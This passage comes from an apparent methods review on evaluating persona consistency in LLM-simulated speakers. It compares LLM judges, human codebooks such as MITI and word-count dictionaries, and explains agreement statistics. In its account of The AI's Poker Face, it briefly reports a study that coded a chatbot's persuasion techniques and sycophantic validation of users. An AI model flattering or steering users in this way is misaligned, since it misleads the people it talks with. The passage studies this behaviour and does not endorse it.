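$$J(P, r_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the judge answers NO} \\ 0 & \text{if the judge answers YES} \end{cases}$$

NO is the passing answer because the prompt asks whether the line contradicts the speaker's background.

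The rule is unclear because the prompt also covers the speaker's intention. The judge should answer YES if the line contradicts the background or "the intention does not align with the provided background", and NO if either the line or the intention does align. A question about meeting times could get a NO because it doesn't contradict the background, or a YES because it doesn't align with it. A line that contradicts the background but has an intention that aligns with it meets the conditions for both answers.

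Using YES to mean failure also seems to cause errors by the judge. In one published transcript, a student whose persona likes connecting different subjects talks about Zeus, Greek tragedy and philosophy. All five of the judge's explanations describe the lines as fitting the persona, but three end in YES, so the student scores 0.4 instead of the 1.0 that the explanations imply.

The opposite mistake happens too. Another student, who is learning about Napoleon, scores 1.0 even though the judge answers NO in one explanation and then writes that the line contradicts the student's background. The judge seems to have confused the student's background with Napoleon's. In the published therapy transcripts, YES means the line is consistent, and the labels match the explanations.

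#### The Ethan transcript

Abdulhai and colleagues' judge sees each line without the rest of the conversation. The effect is clearest in the transcript of Ethan, the character from Wisconsin in the first section. He is 27, studied environmental science and now works on sustainability at a brewery. When his conversation partner asks what brings him to the area, he describes a life that differs from this background.

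| What Ethan says | Judge's verdict | Relation to his description |
|---|---|---|
| He comes from the Pacific Northwest, became a wilderness first responder and works for a search and rescue non-profit | Contradicts | His origin conflicts, his job probably does, and his training is unstated |
| He climbed down a cliff on a rope to reach an injured hiker | Contradicts | Unstated |
| He joined the non-profit through a mentor and has worked with it for over five years | Passes | Continues the invented job |
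| His team works with Indigenous groups on wilderness education | Passes | Continues the invented job |
| He admires these communities' connection to the land, and his programmes have built pride | Passes | Fits his values, but continues the invented job |

Where he comes from clearly contradicts the description. His job probably does too, as "lawyer" would conflict with "doctor", although he could have two jobs. But the description doesn't rule out first-responder training, which would be a natural interest for someone who hikes and camps.

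The judge nevertheless counts missing information as a contradiction. It fails the line about the cliff because Ethan has "no stated background in search and rescue or climbing". No description can include everything about a person, so this standard would also fail lines that mention ordinary details the description leaves out, such as Ethan having a dentist.

Then the judge passes three lines that continue the same invented career. When Ethan says he joined "the non-profit" through a mentor, a reader who has followed the conversation knows that he means the search and rescue group. Someone who sees only that line could think he means the group protecting local waterways where, according to his description, he once interned.

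The judge's score for Ethan is 3/5, or 0.6. If the judge had rated each line alone and failed only contradictions, just the first line would have failed and the score would have been 0.8. If it had rated the lines using the whole conversation and failed every line that relied on the invented job, the score would have been 0.

A second transcript shows that a speaker's score depends heavily on whether an error is visible in each line. According to her description, Deborah lives in West Virginia, but she copies her partner's praise for the parks around Duluth and then repeats it twice with small changes. All three lines name Duluth and fail, so she scores 0.4. Ethan invents an entire career but scores higher because his later lines don't repeat the details that revealed the invention.

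#### A rule for new facts

A construct prompt could tell the judge to fail a line for stating a fact only if the fact conflicts with the description or would be very surprising given it, and never just because the description leaves it out. Under this rule, a speaker could gradually invent an entire life without failing a line. A separate label for new facts would let the researcher see how often this happens. The prompt should also say whether a repeated error counts once, which measures how often the speaker makes new mistakes, or every time, which measures how much of the conversation is out of character.

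Checking the speaker's lines against each other doesn't solve the problem. Abdulhai and colleagues do this with a second metric, line-to-line consistency. In longer conversations, two of their three models became less consistent with their personas but more consistent with their own earlier lines. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that out-of-character lines tend to agree with each other. Ethan's invented career fits this explanation, since he sticks to it throughout.

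### Rules for the hard cases

#### No opportunity to show the behaviour

A speaker may never get the chance to show what the instruction describes. A judge that sees the previous turn could first decide whether that turn gave the speaker an opening, and rate the line only if it did. This is Peng and Shang's idea of relevance. This check adds a decision that the judge can get wrong, and it may leave only a few lines to rate.

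Speakers can also avoid opportunities. *PICon* tests simulated people by interviewing them, and its designers point out that repeated evasion makes consistency "unmeasurable rather than high". They calculate the share of questions that get a real answer, $S_{\text{coop}}$, and the share of later answers that don't contradict earlier ones, $S_{\text{nc}}$, and combine them:

$$IC = \frac{2\,S_{\text{coop}}\,S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

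A speaker who answers one question in ten and never contradicts themselves scores about 0.18 instead of 1.0. This scoring works well for an interview about someone's age and job, but it would unfairly penalise a character who is supposed to be secretive.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) has a judge rate the user's side of a whole conversation from 1 to 5. The lowest score covers both severe contradictions and a speaker who "could be a generic chat user with no persona at all". In a long conversation, never showing a trait is some evidence of not having it, so a low score can be reasonable. But a speaker who had no chance to show the persona, because their partner talked only about the weather, would get the same score as one who contradicted it throughout.

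#### Instructions that apply only under a condition

One of Abdulhai and colleagues' simulated therapy patients is Alex, an IT technician who believes he doesn't deserve his success. His description includes the sentence "When someone compliments you, you deflect or change the topic." In the published transcript, the therapist asks about his fears and his childhood but never clearly compliments him, so it is impossible to tell from it whether Alex follows this part of the description.

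The rest of his description says that Alex always attributes his success to luck, which he can do only when his success comes up. In his first line he says he feels as if he is living "on borrowed time" and that one mistake could bring everything down. The judge fails this line, partly because Alex talks about fearing failure instead of crediting luck. It fails his next line for not showing the usual pattern. Alex scores 0.4, though most readers would probably think both lines suit someone who expects other people to find him out.

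For instructions like these, the researcher can write the condition into the construct prompt and divide the number of times the speaker followed the instruction by the number of times the condition occurred. For the compliments, that would be zero divided by zero, so the result should be "no data". A usable score might require a therapist who gives compliments on purpose, which makes the conversation less natural.

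#### Reported speech

The simplest rule is to count only views that the speaker holds or endorses. It correctly excludes the shopkeepers' doubts, which the Mill Street speaker rejects. But people often express their own opinions by reporting what others think. Someone who says "A lot of people on my street are worried about this" and stops there is probably worried too, yet under this rule the line would be rated neutral.

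In Alex's transcript, a judge confuses two people. Alex says that his father played down his own accomplishments, "so I don't think I learned how to own my successes." The line fits Alex's description well, but the judge fails it, and its explanation treats the father's modesty as if it conflicted with Alex's.

#### Irony

To rate "Oh, brilliant" correctly, the judge has to identify the meaning a typical listener would take from it. The prompt can specify this and include the preceding turns, since sarcasm often depends on them. But if the description suggests irony, the judge may find it in lines that a typical listener would take literally.

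Another simulated patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his frustration behind humour. He tells the therapist he worries that talking about his feelings will get him "bogged down" and that his work will suffer. The judge rates the line as reflecting the instruction, partly because it classifies the line as a joke. There may be a faint pun in it, but the worry seems sincere. A researcher could prompt the judge to flag every line it classifies as ironic, and have people check those lines.

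#### Implied meaning

Almost everyone would hear "The cars will just move to Bridge Road" as an objection, even though the speaker never mentions doubt. A rule that counts only explicit statements would miss it, but counting anything the judge can infer would include too many lines, because a judge can connect nearly any line to a description.

One simulated student prefers to work alone and likes silent time to think before answering. In the transcript, the student asks ordinary questions about nerve cells. The judge rates the first question as reflecting the instruction on the grounds that "actively seeking knowledge" fits a solitary learner, but any student might have asked it.

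A stricter prompt could instruct the model to count a line only if someone without the trait would be noticeably less likely to say it. The nerve-cell questions would then be rated neutral, while the Bridge Road line would still count. The drawback is that a line with only a slight hint of the trait would also be rated neutral, even if many such lines together would be convincing.

*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) asks the judge to look for these hints in how a speaker approaches the task, treats the other person and chooses words. Its five-point scale uses 3 for replies that are "mixed, borderline, or genuinely uncertain". A reply with evidence in both directions can therefore get the same score as one with almost no evidence.

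The prompt in *Mind2Dialogue* requires the judge to give a reason that cites a specific turn whenever the score is below 5, so the judge can give full marks without citing any evidence. Asking it to quote the words that express the trait would make it less likely to pass a line that contains no evidence.

#### Justified changes of mind

In his description, Henry finds it hard to express his emotions and thinks it's a waste of time. The therapist is instructed to push gently past surface-level answers. After four turns of this, Henry admits he is afraid that people will discover he isn't "as put together as I pretend to be". The judge fails the line for being too vulnerable. But someone who finds it hard to open up can still do so, and the therapist had been working towards this moment for the whole conversation.

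Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their metric may penalise justified changes. A judge that sees one line at a time can't distinguish Henry's gradual disclosure from the implausibly quick recoveries of some simulated patients. A prompt could allow a change if something in the conversation would plausibly have persuaded this person. The judge would then need the full conversation and some indication of how stubborn the person is. This judge might also accept real drift, since a supportive therapist gives a patient some reason to feel better in almost every turn.

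A user's description can present a passing reaction as a permanent trait. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users that stand in for real ones when testing AI agents. It describes a failure in which a real user's dissatisfaction with one agent becomes part of the user's profile, so the simulated user keeps criticising a new agent even when its work meets the requirements. A judge comparing the criticism with the profile would rate it as fully consistent.

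Zhou and colleagues argue that a simulated user should keep the real user's goals and limits but respond to what the new agent does. The Mill Street researcher has a similar choice. The line "Fair enough, the traffic study has convinced me" should fail if the instruction is to argue against the closure throughout, but pass if the instruction is to begin as a sceptic and respond honestly to evidence. The researcher has to write down which instruction they mean before the judge starts rating.

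## How does this compare with human coding and with pattern matching?

Researchers turned conversations into numbers long before LLMs existed. In qualitative coding, people read or listen to a conversation and label it using written definitions. In pattern matching, a program searches the text for particular words. An LLM judge works from a written definition, as a human coder does, and can label thousands of lines cheaply, as a program can. But it lacks some of what makes human coding work, and a simple program is still better for some measurements.

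### How people code dialogue

Human coders work from a codebook, which defines each label (called a code), gives rules about what to include and exclude, and lists examples. Researchers can draft the codebook from theory, the data or both.

Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, measured only constructs that an existing theoretical framework had already defined, such as empathy and self-disclosure. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, first identified six rhetorical techniques that a chatbot kept using in conversations with people, then related these to older work in linguistics.

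The coders then need training. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026), a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned a coding scheme from its manual and 20 example transcripts. They then did three practice rounds of ten transcripts each, settling disagreements by discussion, before coding the 100 transcripts used to measure their agreement. They still agreed less about rare codes than about common ones.

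Discussion can also improve the codebook. If two coders label a line differently, one of them may have missed a word. But sometimes both labels fit the definition, and the researchers need to revise it and recode the affected lines.

For this to work, the coders have to label the lines independently and compare their labels line by line. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* compared two ways of checking agreement on therapy sessions, and agreement was generally higher on session totals than on individual utterances. That makes sense, because if one coder finds a single question in the fourth turn and the other finds a single question in the ninth, their totals still match.

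### MITI, a mature codebook

In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients voice their own reasons for a change, such as drinking less, instead of arguing for it. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) sets out a scheme, MITI, for measuring how well a counsellor does this. *From Persuasion to Partnership* describes MITI as the most widely used standard for such measurement in research and training.

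Coders usually listen to a random 20-minute segment of a session. They give the whole segment four scores from 1 to 5, including one for empathy, and count how often ten kinds of behaviour occur, such as asking a question, giving information and confronting the client. They have to know in advance which change the counsellor is working towards.

Moyers and colleagues call a counsellor's turn a "volley" and split it into complete thoughts, which they call utterances. If a counsellor says, "You are worried about your drinking; has this been a problem before?", the turn gets one code for reflecting the client's worry and another for the question. Each code can appear only once per turn, so four questions in a row count as one.

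#### Boundaries and defaults

Much of the manual explains how to tell similar codes apart. For example, a counsellor who calls cardiac rehab the best choice "for most people in your situation" counts as giving information, but one who calls it the best choice "for you" counts as persuading.

Coders also get a default for cases they can't decide:

| If the coder can't decide between | The coder records |
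|---|---|
| Giving information and persuading | Giving information |
| A simple reflection and a complex one, which adds meaning | A simple reflection |
| Confronting and reflecting | Nothing |
| Splitting a turn further and leaving it whole | The turn with fewer splits |

The defaults make coders more consistent and keep them from assigning important codes too easily. They also cause some undercounting, but the direction of that error is known. A construct prompt can include the same kind of rule, such as "if the line could be either sceptical or neutral, label it neutral".

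Human coders leave some speech uncoded, including greetings and remarks like "It's a bit cold in here." Moyers and colleagues also warn coders against forcing an example to fit a code. That advice would have helped the judge that accepted an ordinary question about nerve cells as typical of a solitary learner.

#### Revisions

Version 4.2 revised the scoring for speakers who have no opportunity to show a behaviour. One of the four scores measures whether the counsellor avoids dwelling on the client's arguments against changing. Moyers and colleagues added that a counsellor can do well on this score even if the client never makes such an argument. They also told coders not to penalise a counsellor whose client offers no reasons to change despite the counsellor's efforts.

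Changes like these can make old and new scores incomparable. MITI was derived from a longer scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC). CASAA, the addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico that publishes both, gives MISC a new version number whenever a revision affects coding. Researchers could number their construct prompts in the same way and report which version produced each score.

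#### Costs and limits

Coding this carefully takes a lot of time. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* cites an earlier MITI manual's estimate that coders need more than 40 hours of initial training, and probably weekly group practice after that. According to CASAA, researchers rarely use more detailed schemes because the training and coding take so long.

Human raters can disagree even when they use a mature scheme. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, raters using an earlier version of MITI agreed so little on its five whole-session scores that the researchers dropped them and analysed only the behaviour counts. Moyers and colleagues based MITI's thresholds for "fair" and "good" counselling on expert opinion and had no data to support them.

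A coding scheme designed for human speech may also work differently on chatbot replies. Jha and colleagues used MITI to compare a psychiatrist with three LLMs that wrote replies to the same clients. Complex reflections made up 39% of the psychiatrist's reflections and about 96% of the LLMs'. The LLMs also wrote longer turns, with medians ranging from 27 to about 46 words, compared with 7 for the psychiatrist. Under MITI's rules, a turn counts as a complex reflection if any reflection in it is complex. Longer turns have more chances to qualify, so some of the gap may reflect length rather than skill.

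### What is lost when a codebook becomes a prompt

Suppose two people code the Mill Street line "The shopkeepers doubt they'll keep their customers, but I think they're wrong." One labels it a contradiction, because the speaker is defending the closure. The other labels it neutral, because the speaker rejects only one objection and might still expect the closure to worsen traffic.

The two coders disagree because the codebook doesn't cover what to do when a speaker rejects a single objection, not because either misread the line. They discover this gap only by discussing their disagreement. They might then add a rule that rejecting an objection counts as contradicting scepticism unless the speaker raises another one.

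An LLM judge given the original definition would label the line and go on to the next. If it interprets the definition the same way every time, its repeated ratings will agree perfectly and the gap in the definition will stay hidden. Reading the judge's explanations or comparing judges from different companies can reveal the gap, but only if a researcher looks for it.

The judge may also lack information that the coders had. Moyers and colleagues mark some of their examples "listen for tone", because the same words can be a sympathetic question or an accusation. CASAA requires coders to listen to the recording even in another scheme where they mark up a written transcript. If the Mill Street speaker had said only "Oh, brilliant," a coder with the recording could hear the sarcasm, but a judge with a transcript would have to guess. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by measuring only constructs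 that a reader can observe in the text.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier in the session. MITI coders count a counsellor's praise for the client the first two or three times, but usually stop if the counsellor keeps repeating it. A judge that rates each line separately can't apply that rule, even if the researcher explains it clearly in the prompt.

A manual that suits human coders may not be the best prompt, because they have weeks of practice to absorb a long list of exceptions. Adding more text to a prompt doesn't always help. When Chen and colleagues revised their prompts, simplifying a definition reduced noise more than elaborating on it did. Requiring the judge to cite specific words from the conversation also helped.

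A better approach is for at least two people to code a sample and discuss where they disagree before anyone writes the prompt. The prompt can then include the rules they settle on, and the disputed lines can serve as test cases.

### How *The AI's Poker Face* turned a codebook into a judge

Frantzi and colleagues studied how a chatbot changes people's opinions. Of their 616 participants, 452 talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told some copies of the model to hold one of these positions and gave the others no position.

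Their codebook lists six techniques: enthusiastic validation, introducing new evidence, leading questions, hedging, changing the subject to avoid an argument, and reframing the user's point. For each technique, the coder records whether the chatbot used it and whether it mainly strengthened or weakened the user's claim. Two more codes cover whether the chatbot was sycophantic and whether it engaged with the user's reasons.

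They turned this codebook into a judge as follows:

1. They drew 57 of the 452 transcripts at random, making sure that the sample included each experimental condition and a range of opinion changes.
2. One researcher coded all 57 by hand, going through them sentence by sentence.
3. They used 38 of these to revise the prompt for the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from a different company than the chatbot.
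4. They tested the final prompt on the other 19, where the judge's labels matched the researcher's 92.1% of the time on average.
5. A second member of the team coded the same 19 transcripts as a further check.
6. The judge then coded the full set.

Because the 19 transcripts played no part in revising the prompt, they gave it a fair test.

The final prompt is more specific than the codebook's one-line definitions. For changing the subject, it excludes natural follow-ups and direct rebuttals but includes replies that switch to a different group's problems. It also makes rating sycophancy, which is a matter of overall judgement, more like counting. The judge should look for at least two signs from a list, one of which is five or more instances of excessive validation.

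However, only one person coded the transcripts that shaped the prompt. The 19 test transcripts suggest that a second coder would have helped at that stage. The first researcher found hedging in 14 of them and the second found it in 18, so they disagreed about at least four. The definition covers "softened, cautious, or humble-sounding language", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. If the researchers had discovered this disagreement while revising the prompt, they could have tightened the definition before the judge applied it to hundreds of conversations.

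#### Labels for whole transcripts

The researcher looked for techniques turn by turn, but the judge outputs one yes/no label per technique for the whole transcript, so common techniques get a "yes" in almost every transcript. People and the judge both marked reframing as present in all 19 test transcripts, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done equally well on that technique.

A transcript label also says little about how often something happens. If a chatbot uses a technique in a share $p$ of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance that a conversation with $n$ replies contains it at least once is

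$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $n = 12$, this is about 0.72. A technique that appears in a tenth of the replies would appear in almost three quarters of the transcripts.

The researcher and the judge can agree about a transcript but rely on different passages. One might have found hedging in the second reply and the other in the ninth. Frantzi and colleagues had the judge quote its examples, so someone could check them against the researcher's. But a study that reports the share of lines reflecting an instruction would need to compare the researcher's and the judge's labels line by line.

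### Judges built on counselling instruments

Counselling researchers have spent decades refining rating forms and codebooks, and several recent studies build LLM judges on them.

Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, tested whether this helps. They used 195 practice conversations from three German training programmes. In two of these, medical students talked to patients about tick bites or to parents about vaccinating a baby. In the third, trainee teachers talked to parents about school. Experts had rated each conversation's overall quality.

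Small LLMs gave each transcript several scores from 1 to 5. Some LLMs scored general qualities, such as clarity and engagement, while others scored specific skills from forms that medical experts use, such as naming the patient's feelings. Hallmen and André trained a statistical model on two of the programmes to predict the experts' ratings from these scores, then tested it on the third.

The predictions were scored by how well they ranked the conversations, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order as the experts' and 0 would mean no relationship. Asking about general qualities gave a correlation of 0.32, and asking about the skills from the forms gave 0.42. Combining four LLMs, some with each kind of question, gave 0.52.

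The forms' wording was less useful than their content. In a trial on 30 conversations, the forms' wording for the overall rating gave correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, compared with 0.35 for a rephrased version. This evidence is preliminary, but it fits Chen and colleagues' experience that a definition may need rewriting for an LLM. This may be because the items on a form are brief reminders for experts who already know what to look for.

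The results were best for the trainee teachers, although none of the questions quoted the form the experts used to rate them. So the benefit may come from asking about concrete skills that different forms share, rather than from matching a particular form. The experts rated whole conversations, so the study can't show whether an LLM would recognise these skills in a single line.

#### Coding every turn

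Chen and colleagues rated 243,407 individual turns from 1,610 therapy sessions with 37 clients. They adapted most of their prompts from established scales, for example scoring three parts of empathy as absent, weak or strong. They also borrowed the concept of reflections from motivational interviewing, but combined simple and complex reflections into one category and used the two types only as examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini rated every turn three times, and they averaged the results.

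To check the ratings, 27 trained students each spent 15 to 17 hours labelling a sample, more than 400 hours in total. The students practised and discussed examples together, while the judge was given only the prompts. The judge agreed well with the students overall, but with GPT-4o-mini agreement was poor for fear, anxiety and depression, which are easy to confuse in a transcript.

Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *Move by Move*, compared how chatbots and human therapists conduct therapy. They started from a list of 60 items that describe whole sessions, and worked with psychologists to reduce it to ten "moves" that a reader can recognise in a single turn. Their codebook defines moves by what a turn does, not by its grammar. For example, the question "What evidence supports that idea?" counts as a challenge because it tests the client's belief. One turn can contain several moves.

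Five psychologists who hadn't helped design the codebook each labelled every therapist turn in 19 real sessions (868 turns) and 18 simulated ones. The judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled each turn five times, and Baldo and colleagues used the majority label. On the real sessions, the judge agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with each other.

The psychologists agreed least about "support change", which covers encouraging a client's hope, confidence or reasons for changing. The judge's agreement with them was also low. When trained people apply a definition in different ways, there is no single standard for the judge to match, and a better model won't fix that. Baldo and colleagues advise caution about results for this move. Their clearest result was that the chatbots asked for information much more often than human therapists did, and this is one of the easiest moves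 to recognise.

### Pattern matching

#### Regular expressions

A regular expression describes the strings a program should look for. For example, `\bdoubt(s|ed)?\b` finds "doubt", "doubts" and "doubted". The `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the program skips "doubtless".

This expression matches the shopkeepers' doubts as well as the speaker's. Searching for "I doubt" instead would exclude the shopkeepers, but it would miss "I really doubt it" and match "I doubt anyone will miss the cars", which supports the closure. Each fix handles one more phrase, and people can express scepticism in too many ways to list.

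#### Word-count dictionaries

A dictionary in this sense is a list of words that belong to a category. The best known is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues created to help them analyse essays. As *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (2025) explains, most of its scores are the percentage of a text's words that fall into a category:

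$$s_c = 100 \times \frac{n_c}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of words in category $c$, and $n$ is the total number of words. The categories include certainty and tentativeness, which *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) used to compare explanations written by LLMs.

Suppose the Mill Street researcher makes a category for scepticism that contains the word "doubt". The line about Bridge Road has 14 words, one of which is "doubt", so it scores 7.1%. The line about the shopkeepers has 12 words and scores 8.3%, although its speaker isn't sceptical. The first speaker's line would have scored 16.7% if it had ended after "I doubt this will cut traffic", so adding a reason for the doubt more than halved the score.

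Percentages like these are more meaningful for long texts, where a single word changes them less. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) used ten LIWC categories, including politeness and power, to compare disputes between people with disputes between LLMs. It compared how often the words appeared in whole conversations, so it didn't depend on scoring any particular line correctly.

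But a longer text doesn't correct an error that is always in the same direction. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) lists "yeah" and "okay" among the sample words for LIWC's "assent" category, so a speaker who kept answering with a scornful "Yeah, right" would score as more agreeable the more often they said it.

#### Do dictionaries do worse?

*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) compared a dictionary with a method based on word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, with similarly used words close together. Both methods started from the same word lists, but the dictionary counted only exact matches, while the embedding method also took related words into account.

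The embedding method did better, especially when people expressed themselves indirectly, emotionally or in fragments. Both methods used the same lists, so the difference came from how they used them. However, the dictionary was deliberately simple, and a larger one might have done better.

Neither method was an LLM judge, so the study is only indirect evidence about how a judge would compare with a dictionary. Recognising related words would help with a line like "I'm not convinced," but the line about the shopkeepers also requires working out whose doubt it is.

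*Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026) tested whether LIWC scores improved the detection of depression in five datasets. It found little evidence of a stable improvement, although the datasets were small. It suggests that LLM ratings could account for context and negation, but would depend on a particular prompt and model. It still recommends LIWC as a baseline because anyone can check which words produced a score.

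#### Where rules are enough

Some instructions are about the words themselves. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether LLMs follow instructions that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. If the Mill Street speaker's instruction were to mention Bridge Road in every answer, a text search would be the right method, because an LLM judge would cost more and might miscount.

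Ibrahim and colleagues used judges for 13 human-like behaviours, but they measured a 14th, the use of first-person pronouns, by counting words such as "I" and "my". Counting works here because using these words is the behaviour being measured, so no interpretation is needed except in rare cases, such as when a chatbot drafts an email in the user's voice.

Pronouns were so common that they dominated the category that included them, so Ibrahim and colleagues also published charts that left them out.

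Coders may agree closely on something that isn't worth measuring. Early MISC coders timed how long the counsellor and the client each talked. According to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code v. 2.1*, their agreement was nearly perfect, usually above 0.95, but CASAA dropped the measurement because it took time and added little information.

### The five Mill Street lines, coded three ways

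Suppose two people code the speaker's lines from a recording, using the codebook with their new rule about rejecting an objection. An LLM judge rates a transcript of the same lines, but its prompt gives the original definition without that rule. A dictionary counts "doubt", "worry" and "unlikely" as sceptical, and "love", "great" and "brilliant" as supportive. The judge's labels are invented, but a capable model could plausibly give them.

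| Line | Human coders | LLM judge | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I doubt this will cut traffic. The cars will just move to Bridge Road." | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| "I love this plan. We should start tomorrow." | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| "Is the next meeting at six or at seven?" | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| "The shopkeepers doubt they'll keep their customers, but I think they're wrong." | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
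| "Oh, brilliant. The last road closure only gave us four years of traffic jams." | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |

All three methods agree about the first three lines, where the speaker's opinion, or lack of one, is obvious from individual words.

The dictionary, the judge and the human coders all label the line about the shopkeepers differently. The dictionary matches the word "doubt" but cannot identify who is doubting. The judge takes into account that the speaker rejects the doubt, but labels the line neutral because the speaker hasn't endorsed the closure. The human coders would have split between neutral and contradiction if they hadn't already discussed this case. The judge's label is reasonable under the original definition, and adding the new rule to its prompt would probably change it.

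The dictionary also scores the sarcastic line as supportive because it counts "brilliant" as praise. Adding "traffic jams" to the sceptical words would offset this, but it would also count against a supporter who said the closure would end traffic jams. The judge can use the line's second sentence to recognise the sarcasm.

The scores make the dictionary look more accurate than the judge, even though the judge agrees with the human coders on more lines. If lines have to express scepticism, all three methods give the speaker 2/5. If lines only have to avoid contradicting it, the human coders and the dictionary give 3/5, while the judge gives 4/5. The dictionary matches the human coders on both scores because its two errors cancel out, as those of the "doubt" rule did in the first section. The judge disagrees with the human coders about only one line, but that line changes its second score.

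### Choosing and combining methods

| | Human coders | LLM judge | Pattern matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The whole conversation, with tone of voice if there is a recording | Whatever text the researcher includes | Only the words or strings in the rule |
| Transparency | Coders can explain and debate their labels, but some of their judgement stays unwritten | Anyone can read the prompt and the explanations, but an explanation may not show what produced the label | Anyone can trace a label to the exact words |
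| Repeatability | Varies between people and over time, and improves with training | Usually high with the same model and prompt, but may change with either | Identical every time |
| Cost | Many hours of training and coding | Low per line, plus a human-coded sample to check it | Almost nothing per line, plus the time to write the rules |
| Typical error | Coders interpret a vague definition differently, or lose concentration | The judge applies one questionable interpretation to every line | The rule misses implied meaning and counts words used in another sense |

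The simplest way to combine the methods is to use each for the measurements it suits, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with pronouns. For an instruction like "be sceptical, and keep every answer under 50 words", a judge can rate the scepticism and a word counter can check the length.

A judge can also label the lines while a fixed rule turns the labels into a decision. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot counsellors by using an LLM to simulate clients who smoke. LLM classifiers labelled whether each client utterance was for or against quitting. A rule then raised or lowered a score based on the last ten turns, and the client became willing to discuss next steps only once the score reached 3. If a client moved on too early, a researcher could look up the labels that caused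 it, but the rule can't correct a wrong label.

A judge can also identify the lines on which a rule is likely to fail, such as those with reported speech. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions a 2025 study that used GPT-4o to recognise reported speech. In the Mill Street study, the judge could use one prompt to identify whose opinion a line reports and a second to rate only the speaker's own opinions.

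Using a dictionary to select lines for the judge saves money but is riskier. A search for "doubt" would discard the sarcastic line before the judge rated it. The filter is safe only if the construct almost always comes with particular words. Researchers can check this by having people code some of the discarded lines.

A dictionary is more useful as a comparison. If the judge's labels match the human coders' no better than the dictionary's do, the study doesn't need a judge. If they match better, the lines on which the judge and the dictionary disagree are good ones for people to read. In the example, these are the lines with the shopkeepers and the sarcasm. People should also read a random sample of the other lines, because both methods can be wrong in the same way. For example, both might mistake "I'd love to see them try it" for support.

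## What does agreement with human raters show?

Researchers usually check a judge by having people label a sample of the same text and counting how often the judge gives the same label. This count can be misleading. If only 5 of the 100 lines in a meeting express scepticism, a judge that always answers "no" will match a careful coder on 95 lines but miss all 5 sceptical ones.

### Correcting for chance

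Cohen's kappa compares two raters and discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of lines on which the raters agree. The other term, $p_e$, is the share on which they would agree if they handed out labels at random but used each label as often as before. If one rater marks a share $a$ of the lines as sceptical and the other marks a share $b$, then

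$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

Suppose a coder and a judge each mark 20 of 100 lines as sceptical, and both mark 15 of the same lines. They agree on those 15 and on the 75 that neither marked, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.68, which gives a kappa of 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. The judge that always answers "no" gets 0, because it agrees with the coder no more often than expected by chance.

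Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each line, and estimates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together. Different people can rate different lines, as long as every line gets the same number of ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing ratings, and on an ordered scale it can count a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. Weighted Cohen's kappa also counts close ratings as partial agreement.

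### When 89.5% agreement gives a kappa of zero

One of the codes that Frantzi and colleagues checked on their 19 test transcripts, "Questions", covers leading questions by the chatbot. The researcher marked it as present in all 19 transcripts and the judge marked it in 17, so they agreed on 17 of 19, or 89.5%. Chance agreement is

$$p_e = \frac{19}{19}\times\frac{17}{19} + \frac{0}{19}\times\frac{2}{19} = \frac{17}{19}$$

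This is the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

When only one rater gives every item the same label, observed and chance agreement are always equal, so kappa is zero. It would have been zero here even if the judge had found leading questions in only one transcript and agreement had been 5%. The zero therefore doesn't mean that the judge was guessing. If both raters give every item that same label, the formula becomes 0/0, as happened with the code for reframing.

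The judge found 17 of the 19 cases of leading questions that the researcher found, a true-positive rate of 89.5% (95% confidence interval roughly 69% to 97%). The sample had no transcript without leading questions, so the true-negative rate, the share of cases without them that the judge labels correctly, is unknown. The 89.5% therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise leading questions.

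Counting the two kinds of error separately makes the results for the other codes easier to interpret too:

| Code | Agreement | Kappa | Present cases the judge got right | Absent cases the judge got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 89.5% | 0 | 17 of 19 | No absent cases |
| Hedging | 89.5% | 0.729 | 13 of 14 | 4 of 5 |
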